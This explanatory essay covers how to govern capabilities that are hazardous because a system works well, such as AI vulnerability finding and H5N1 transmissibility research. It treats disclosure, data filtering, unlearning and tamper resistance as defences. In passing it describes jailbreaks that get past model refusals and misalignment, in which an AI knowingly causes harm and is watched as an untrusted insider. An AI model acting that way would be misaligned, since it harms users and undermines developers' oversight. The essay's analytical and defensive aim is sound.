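# Governing AI Capabilities That Are Hazardous by Competence Rather Than by Defect

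## What makes a capability hazardous rather than defective?

A capability hazard is a danger that comes from a system doing something well. The newest examples come from artificial intelligence (AI). A language model that can find security flaws in program code helps both the people who maintain the code and people who want to break into it. A model with a good command of biology can speed up medical research or help someone who is trying to make a weapon. Most safety rules deal with products that fail, such as a brake that does not hold, a program that crashes or a chatbot that invents a dosage. Engineers can look for the fault in these products and repair it, but a capability hazard has no fault to repair. Governments, companies and scientists have therefore had to handle it in other ways, notably in research on dangerous viruses and, in 2026, with AI models that developers released only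 to selected organisations.

Such abilities are usually called dual-use, meaning that they can be used for both benefit and serious harm. In export control, the term covers only goods with both civilian and military uses, but debates about AI and biology mostly use the broader sense. Taken literally, the term fits almost everything, including kitchen knives, so it is useful only when the possible harm is severe.

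*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies risk methods from older branches of engineering, separates competence-based hazards, where a system succeeds at something people do not want, from incompetence-based hazards, where it fails at something they do want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, using the term "misdirected competence". The 2025 paper keeps the distinction for a practical reason, though it grants that every harmful success could also be called a design fault, since a better-designed model would not have helped the wrong people. A tester looking for failures can compare the system with a specification and use standard measures such as accuracy and robustness. A system can pass all of those tests and still succeed at something harmful. To find such hazards, the tester has to ask what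 else people could do with a system that works as intended, and that list is open-ended. The paper also expects the larger harms to come from competence, but this is a forecast rather than a measured result.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) goes further and treats the capability itself as the hazard. In Chin's account of chemical and biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury. The hazard exists before anyone has done anything wrong, and it may never lead to harm. Chin admits that the choice of what to call the hazard is partly subjective, but treating the capability as the hazard matches what leading AI developers do when they test models for dangerous abilities before release.

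### How a software flaw gets repaired

Computer security has a well-rehearsed routine for dangerous discoveries, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It deals with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a system that others can exploit and the system's maker can repair. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, published by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how the routine ideally works.

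1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software.
2. The vendor checks the report, acknowledges it, and tells the finder what the repair will be and when it will appear. The finder agrees to publish on the same day.
3. The vendor prepares the repair, called a patch. The finder may test it, and the two sides exchange drafts of their public notices. Other companies that depend on the software may get the patch early.
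4. On the agreed date the vendor releases the patch and both sides publish. The flaw then gets an entry in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same thing.

Deadlines discourage vendors from ignoring vulnerability reports. Under the *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), officials may disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach an unresponsive vendor, even if there is no patch. The AI company Anthropic, whose models now find flaws in large numbers, has set shorter deadlines in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it aims to share details after 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest, instead of the previous 90. Once a patch exists, it will generally wait another 30 days before publishing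 full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Governments still support coordinated disclosure. TechInformed reported in *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* that five bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on it in July.

Every step depends on the patch. Secrecy is tolerable because it has an end date, and the flaw can then be published because it no longer works against anyone who has updated. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this field can be so open. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

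A patch ends the danger only where someone installs it. Security people call the interval between disclosure and widespread installation the patch gap, and AI is making it more dangerous. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks. Users therefore have less time to install the patch, but those who install it in time are still safe from that flaw.

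### The same steps applied to a model that finds flaws

Suppose now that testers discover that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. They report this privately to the developer, who confirms it. So far the routine works as before.

When a capability is hazardous rather than defective, it is hard to say what the developer should correct. Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from explicit training by Anthropic, and the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. A developer can try to remove such an ability, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that removal methods are not always reliable and also remove some useful abilities. A published notice about a software flaw tells users what to install, but a notice about an unrepaired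 ability leaves them with nothing to install, and releasing the model gives the ability to anyone who asks for it.

Defenders might be able to remove the hazard by running the model first and patching every flaw it finds before attackers can exploit it, but this would change the world's software and leave the model exactly as capable as before. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) raises the possibility that a defender could eventually become invulnerable this way, if flawless code is possible at all. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed about 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, roughly one in eight. That share should rise because patches take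 time, but human checking and repair are the bottleneck, and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that defenders need to see an attack to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides applied ideas from that field too quickly. Their best example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful, old and nearly universal, and which nobody can fix with an update. Private early warning is still worth adopting from computer security, because it gives defenders time to prepare even when there is no patch.

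### Bypasses, disobedience and other mixed cases

Developers use safeguards to block or limit harmful use of a hazardous ability without removing the ability itself. For instance, a model may refuse certain requests, or a separate filter may stop the answer. Users sometimes get past these safeguards with a trick called a jailbreak. A jailbreak exposes a defect, because the safeguard failed to produce the refusal the developer intended. Reporting, repairing and publishing such defects works well enough. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page accordingly accepts reports of universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many harmful requests, alongside reports of ordinary security flaws. But the repair blocks only one way of reaching the ability, which the model still has. When a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, the public learns about the safeguard but nothing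 new about what the model can do.

A model that acts against its instructions poses a third kind of problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody intends harm, and the system does not know what its output will cause. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also distinguishes misbehaviour from bugs and capability failures, because neither involves a model pursuing goals contrary to its developer's.

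The difference matters because misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Checking customers' identities helps a lot against misuse but very little against a model that causes trouble on its own initiative. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend better training and, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider whose access and actions need watching. But a misaligned model can do only as much damage as its abilities allow, so evidence that a model lacks an ability is evidence of safety against both misuse and misalignment. Competence and defect can also cause harm together, as when a model plans very well but follows safety rules badly. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas overlap, and anyone classifying a real incident should expect to use more than one.

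### What oversight can still change

Since no final repair is available, oversight can change only the capability itself, who has access to it, and how well the world is protected against it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed version of this list, based on the order in which harm happens: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, that use causes initial damage, and wider consequences follow. Oversight can intervene before any of these stages.

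Changing the capability means not building it, keeping relevant material out of training, or trying to remove it afterwards. This addresses the hazard at its source but also blocks legitimate uses, since a model that knows no virology cannot help a bioterrorist, a student or a vaccine researcher. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They would restrict capabilities only where the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and a targeted restriction is available.

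How far a developer can change access to a model depends on how it releases the model. Under hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can filter those requests, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can also limit a model or a function to vetted users, which is known as trusted access. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which benefits researchers and small companies. However, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) tentatively concludes that publishing models in this way favours attackers more than publishing ordinary software does. Parameters can also become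 public without the developer intending it, as when Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet one week after Meta began supplying it to researchers on request.

Refusals are hard to place in this scheme. Bernardi and colleagues count training a model to refuse as a change to what developers build, while Shah and colleagues list it among the measures that keep bad actors from using an ability the model still has. The second reading fits jailbreaks better, because a refusal that a clever user can get around restricts access imperfectly without changing the capability itself.

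Protecting the world means accepting that some people will have the capability and reducing the damage it does. Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a criminal who has a model write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to spot such messages, let very few people open the most sensitive files, and plan for leaks. None of this requires the cooperation of whoever built the model, which becomes important as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. As costs fall, controls on development and access have to cover more developers, and eventually they miss one. Protection is slower and more expensive to arrange, and it may not be sufficient for some dangers.

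### Why virology is the usual precedent

The usual precedent is virology, because there too the hazard was the successful result. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger properties, and the policy debate concerns those that could make it more dangerous to people. When two laboratories produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the experiments had worked, and no correction to the resulting papers would have made the finding safer. Virology also has ordinary defects, such as a laboratory leak or a mislabelled vial, and better containment can deal with those, but a faultless laboratory would still have had the virus and the knowledge of how to make it. Nobody could count on a vaccine either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, which weakens the case that publication helps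 defenders. The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because people who download the weights keep the model, much as readers of a paper keep what they have learned, whereas a developer can still switch off a hosted model.

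## Can a dangerous capability be removed from an AI model?

The comparison with virology assumes that a developer cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model or prevent it from forming. Since 2025 several research groups have tested that assumption by training models, and in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removal on a commercial model. Models trained without texts on a biological subject had little knowledge of it, but Moonshot's model lost only a small part of its hacking ability.

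### Filtering, unlearning and safeguards

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and has it practise tasks such as programming.

In data filtering, the developer uses software to remove documents on the hazardous subject before training, so the model never acquires the knowledge. The developer has to choose what to remove before anyone can test the model, and correcting a bad choice may mean repeating the most expensive part of training.

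Unlearning means training a model that already has hazardous knowledge a little further, to make it worse at that subject without affecting others. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representations of the hazardous subject towards a random pattern while holding the rest in place. Unlearning works on existing models and takes far less compute than pretraining a new one. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that an ability is extremely hard to remove after pretraining. Unlearning often seems to suppress knowledge without erasing it.

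Safeguards leave the ability in place, and refusal is hardly an option for some models. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that models of proteins and genomes mostly work on biological sequences rather than ordinary-language requests. Such a model has no representation of its user's intent and cannot refuse to help, so its developer has to rely on controlling the training data, the weights and access.

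### Language models that never read the material

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers trained several models from scratch with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of differently filtered text. The filtering was meant to remove biological knowledge that stands in for weapons knowledge but is not very dangerous itself.

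The filter checked documents against a list of telltale terms and kept those containing fewer than two. The strictest version removed all the others, about 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed some of the others to a second program, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to restore harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

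The standard multiple-choice test in this area is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, while blind guessing among four options would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no decline in knowledge outside biology or in common-sense reasoning. They also tried the more aggressive step of adding documents with false information about the subject to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

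Removing whole documents from training data is imprecise. A history of a city may contain one paragraph on an epidemic, and the developer must either lose the history or keep the paragraph. Small amounts of leftover text matter too. The early language model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through documents that were supposed to be in English. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual words and phrases. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject they wanted to preserve.

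The largest model trained on filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents instead gave a figure of about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and about the same in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, although commercial models can be more than a thousand times larger than those in this experiment.

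Rathi and Radford also addressed a common worry about filtering, that a model must understand dangerous material to recognise and refuse it. After the same refusal training, models trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, and refused ordinary questions at nearly the same rate. Models trained on data with whole documents removed did worse, and often refused harmless questions too.

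### Biological models trained without viruses

Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. Researchers use them to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones, and developers usually publish the weights. Developers have favoured filtering the training data as a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

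*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines what excluding viral data achieves in protein models of different sizes. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without that data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 percent of the entries.

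Training without viral proteins weakened the models mainly on viral proteins. On one task, predicting how changes to a protein affect it, the filtered models improved from the smallest size to the largest by only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but by 99 percent as much on all other proteins. Most of the measured loss came from one viral family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. Maiwald and colleagues add that their tests measure skill at prediction, and that no benchmark yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm.

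### How long removal lasts

Because users can retrain open-weight models, researchers judge removal partly by how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge. On this measure, filtering the training data does much better than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, more than ten times as much as models treated only after pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing word-level filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, an unlearning method.

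The newest results improve on filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They pretrained models on filtered text, but every 50 steps they also trained them to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Compared with filtering alone, this increased the retraining needed to recover the removed knowledge threefold in their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, and more than twentyfold at about one billion parameters. Even at the larger size, that retraining took only about a ten-thousandth as much text as pretraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a perfect filter guarantees that a model holds no information from the removed texts, but does not determine how quickly the model could learn them later.

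Researchers have restored removed knowledge in both language and protein models. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost below $100 in each case, provided suitable data is available.

That last condition is why some biologists want to govern the data as well as the models. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a tighter bottleneck than computing power. They note that the fairly harmless data and test questions in their area cost more than $200,000 to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls on sensitive pathogen data in *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (2026).

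When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families and barely changed on the rest. Narrow controls on data could therefore spare most research, since models did not easily make up for the missing data with what they learned about other viruses. But such controls would do little about any family that regulators left off the list. They also come late for protein sequences, because most of the relevant ones are already public. I expect them to work best on measurements that laboratories have yet to make or publish.

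### Moonshot's experiment with hacking

Moonshot had little reason to rely on safeguards. British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them.

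When training the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material and tried to keep general coding skill. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

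| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The drop from 90.5 to 81 percent is between two versions of the same new model. The released version still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Training had added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them. Moonshot did meet its own, more modest goal, because the released version does not beat DeepSeek's open model on this test, as the uncut version would have. Coding ability stayed high, at 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4.

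Moonshot made its cuts late in training, however. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training. According to a Korean summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), Moonshot made the cuts in the practice tasks and in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Filtering from the start might remove more, but Moonshot's figures cannot show how much.

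### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

Filtering training data worked for biological knowledge in a study by O'Brien and colleagues, but other teams that filtered out toxic text did not reliably get safer models. O'Brien's team suspects this is partly because some behaviours need more precise information than others. Scientific facts are exact and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can find most of them, whereas a model can learn to be rude or to go along with harmful requests without seeing any particular document.

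They did not test hacking, but the reasoning extends to it fairly naturally. Many facts about a pathogen are known only because somebody measured them, and a model that has never seen the measurements cannot easily work them out. But a software flaw is present in the code, and a model that understands the code well enough can find it without having read about it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, fits this account. A developer who wanted to filter out everything that contributes to such a skill would have to remove much of the programming material from the training data.

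This division is imperfect. Hacking also draws on specific knowledge, such as worked examples of past attacks, and Moonshot's 9.5 points may largely reflect the loss of that knowledge. Biology also involves planning and troubleshooting, which a model can partly learn from harmless laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use biological information well when someone supplied it, because filtering had left their ability to read and reason intact.

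### The cost to legitimate users

The filtering experiments mostly measure how much a model loses in neighbouring subjects, and that loss is small. But virologists need the removed subject itself. Chan and colleagues note that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Removing capabilities could also hurt security teams. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing which ones are urgent.

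Developers have some ways to reduce this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could filter its training data and then give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model's parameters. The developer can then delete that part for general release and keep it for vetted users. Both arrangements require the developer to keep control of the fuller version, so they do not help a virologist who needs open weights.

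### How far the premise holds

A developer who decides early enough can train a language model that largely lacks a chosen body of biological knowledge and is about as good at everything else, so the claim that no fix exists is too strong in this case. If the model is hosted and outsiders cannot freely retrain its weights, this comes reasonably close to removal. If the weights are open, it is better described as a delay, whose length depends on who has the data needed to train the knowledge back in.

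Developers can remove dangerous capabilities from specialised biological models in a similarly selective way, but the protection is weak once the weights are public, and refusals cannot make up for that weakness. The case for controlling data and access is strongest for these models.

Hacking ability seems hard to remove from an AI model. The only direct evidence is one company's test of its own model, in which attempts to cut the ability late in training left most of it in place. A better attempt could remove more, but there is good reason to expect this difficulty with any skill so close to ordinary programming.

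Unlike a software patch, even successful filtering of training data affects only future models and leaves existing ones as capable as they were.

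## What happened when the H5N1 transmissibility papers came up for publication?

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper on H5N1, a bird flu virus, to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both groups had produced H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

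H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died, although *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that this figure leaves out anyone who fell ill and never saw a doctor. Before the experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could ever spread easily among mammals. Health authorities had good reason to want the answer, but the full papers might also help someone start a pandemic.

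### The advice to withhold the details

The manuscripts reached the White House National Security Staff, who took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on legitimate biological research that others could misuse. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, gives this account in *H5N1*. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies*, points out that NSABB had no legal authority to stop or change a paper.

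NSABB had reviewed alarming manuscripts before. An NIH table attached to testimony by the arms control researcher Elisa Harris (2016) lists three from 2005, two on the 1918 pandemic flu virus and one on smallpox genomes. The board supported publishing all three and mainly asked for more text on the benefits and safety measures.

This time its members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. HHS announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011. Board members explained it the next month in an article included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. Their proposal would let the world know that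 H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and prepare for it, without revealing how to cause the adaptation.

Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need were still supposed to get the full details, and the government said it was working on a secure way to provide them. The authors and both journals accepted the advice, although they did not have to. Holtcamp reports that *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written, transparent plan for giving the missing information to all responsible scientists who asked for it, which the government had not yet done.

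### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. It paused experiments, whereas NSABB members had discussed a pause in publishing such results. The researchers agreed not to try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or to work with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies promised to observe the pause too, while other H5N1 research continued. The researchers later extended the moratorium and ended it after a year. It gave governments time to review safety rules, but it could not settle what to do with the two papers already written.

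The World Health Organization (WHO) had its own stake in whether the results were published. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses and share in the benefits. The scientists who led the new studies had received their samples through WHO's surveillance network. If the countries where H5N1 was circulating could not see the results, they might reasonably ask why they should keep sending viruses.

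WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including people directly involved in the work and representatives of affected countries. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They reached a consensus that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, and they preferred full disclosure from a public health perspective. But before publication, they wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of the safety conditions for further work. WHO had asked the group for practical solutions and set aside the wider debate about whether such research was acceptable, so the group's conclusion is strongest as evidence of whether restricted sharing was feasible.

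### What changed the board's mind

HHS called NSABB back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The members received the revised manuscripts, unpublished information about the virus in the field, and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

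The majority explained in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that it now thought neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Many people had believed that they were both. According to Yong's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?* (2012), Fouchier blamed a misconception within the board and admitted that the original manuscript could have been clearer. The editor of *Science* also stressed that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, CIDRAP News reported in *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012).

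Accounts differ on whether the revised papers contained new data. Yong reported that they contained none, only clearer wording. But *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a 2012 presentation by Amy Patterson, the NIH official in charge of science policy, listed additional data as well as clarifications. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, suspected that the members would have voted no again if the papers had come back unchanged. Secrecy probably prolonged the misunderstanding. Fouchier did not feel free to discuss the details while the journal and the board were reviewing them, and the public did not learn about the lower lethality until March.

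The majority also rated the benefits higher than before. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the field suggested that knowing about particular mutations could help officials recognise dangerous strains, judge the risk and choose strains for vaccines. The board said only that the data "may" help and that the idea needed more research. The evidence was still confidential, so outsiders could not check how strong it was.

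The majority believed that withholding the papers was also risky, because other countries might think the United States was keeping back useful health information and might cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

The board also described its test differently. In January its members said they favoured redaction because the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. In March its public statement started from a general rule in favour of openness, with an exception for information that someone could directly misuse to create "a significant and immediate risk" (NSABB, 2012). The new wording gave more weight to how soon misuse could happen, and the revised papers looked reassuring on that point.

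In interviews, two members described other influences on the vote. Keim told reporters that a new federal policy on reviewing risky research at an earlier stage, issued around the time of the meeting, had affected his view, because he worried most about the next experiment. Ken Berns told Holtcamp that redaction had proved unworkable, since there was no good international way to pass on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". The majority called for such a mechanism in its findings but did not give its absence as a reason to publish. If Berns was right, restricted sharing was no longer available, so the vote does not show that most members preferred full publication to it.

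The board still asked that Fouchier's paper leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The NIH director, Francis Collins, and the HHS secretary accepted the board's advice in April, according to a public statement by Collins (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year, after he obtained a Dutch export licence.

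### The dissenters' case

The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper thought that its data were "immediately and directly enabling" and that the modified viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain. The experiments could not settle the disagreement because, as WHO's report on the Geneva meeting had already noted, neither study was designed to establish how lethal or how transmissible the viruses were. Keim also accepted that the ferrets' survival did not rule out danger to people.

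The dissenters also doubted that the findings would soon be useful. Viruses might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so too much attention to the published mutations could distract from more important ones. The dissenters also considered existing surveillance too weak to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, so most of the benefit depended on a system that did not exist, even though the risk was immediate. They supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which they thought would enable misuse less directly, and agreed with the majority that the government needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively.

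One of the six, Michael Osterholm, criticised the meeting in a letter to NIH that soon leaked. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's research centre publishes, summarised the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm thought officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that would lead to full publication, although he did not suggest a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research. Nobody from frontline surveillance spoke, and experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change practice without major new resources. He also complained that the security briefing left out the risk of irresponsible scientists repeating the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

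Patterson rejected the charge in a reply, which CIDRAP News covered in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that members had received the draft agenda a week in advance and that NIH had found no comments from Osterholm. She added that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance work, and that many members had called the security briefing thorough.

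The meeting was closed and the briefing was classified, so outsiders cannot judge who was right about them. But NIH was in an awkward position whatever its officials intended, because it had funded both studies and, as Harris points out, also funded and staffed NSABB. Ehrlich, who voted with Osterholm, later proposed replacing the board with an independent presidential commission that would limit an agency's part in discussions of research it had funded.

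### Why restricted sharing failed

NSABB's original plan was a sensible compromise in principle, and even the members who disagreed in March still wanted something like it. It failed because several practical problems arose together.

The details would have had to go to many people in many countries who could use them for surveillance, and the Geneva participants doubted that so many recipients could keep them confidential. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later raised the same difficulty at a meeting described in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). He asked who would hold the data, who would decide who could see them, and how a university or public health laboratory would keep them secret.

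Redaction would also have concealed less than it seemed to. Both groups had used well-known methods, and some people at the Geneva meeting thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. Redaction might still have stopped less skilled people, but it would have done little to stop the experts most able to misuse the work.

US export rules exempt the results of fundamental research, but only if researchers publish them and share them broadly. According to Harris, restricted details could therefore lose the exemption, and Americans might then need a licence to share them with foreign scientists. The plan to keep the details out of the journals would thus have made it harder to send them to the countries that had H5N1 outbreaks. Harris also sees some benefit in this, since a licence application at least provides an orderly, lawful way to decide who should receive the information.

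All this needed an organisation to run it and international agreement on security, access and liability. The Geneva group did not think anyone could arrange that quickly, and it considered the public health need urgent. It accepted that other research might need such a mechanism in future. In March, NSABB went further and urged the government to build one quickly, because more findings of this kind were likely to appear very soon.

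In May 2012 NIH was still working on a way to share sensitive findings only with selected readers. *Nature* decided that year that, as a general policy, it would neither redact key findings nor send them only to selected readers. In 2014 Ehrlich wrote that the board had looked hard for a balance between openness and security but had not found one. When the National Academies returned to the subject in 2016 and 2017, experts were still proposing who might hold such information.

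Progress has been slow partly because these cases are rare. By 2016, the government had asked NSABB to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade. At a National Academies meeting, Carrie Wolinetz of NIH doubted whether a formal bureaucratic process made sense for researchers who come forward with a worrying manuscript, since few would. That attitude is understandable for an agency with limited staff, but it means the next difficult paper will likely arrive before there is a system to deal with it.

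Redaction did work in a simpler case. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research of concern*, knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences on security grounds. The toxin researchers had raised the concern themselves, so nobody had to persuade them, and the journal waived its usual rule. The withheld information was also a single, well-defined item.

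### What the findings were used for

The best-documented use came soon after publication. In 2013 H5N1 infected 26 people in Cambodia and killed 14. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, describe how a team from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that many patients carried viruses that partly matched the laboratory ones. This raised the alarm, and WHO coordinated work on a candidate vaccine. The quick response is thought to have sped up development of a possible vaccine by at least a month.

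Adam and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove whether the response prevented a pandemic. A matched vaccine would still have taken at least three to six months to roll out, too late to affect the peak of an epidemic. Investigators later found that the virus had not spread between people, and that the worrying changes had arisen in patients after infection, not in poultry.

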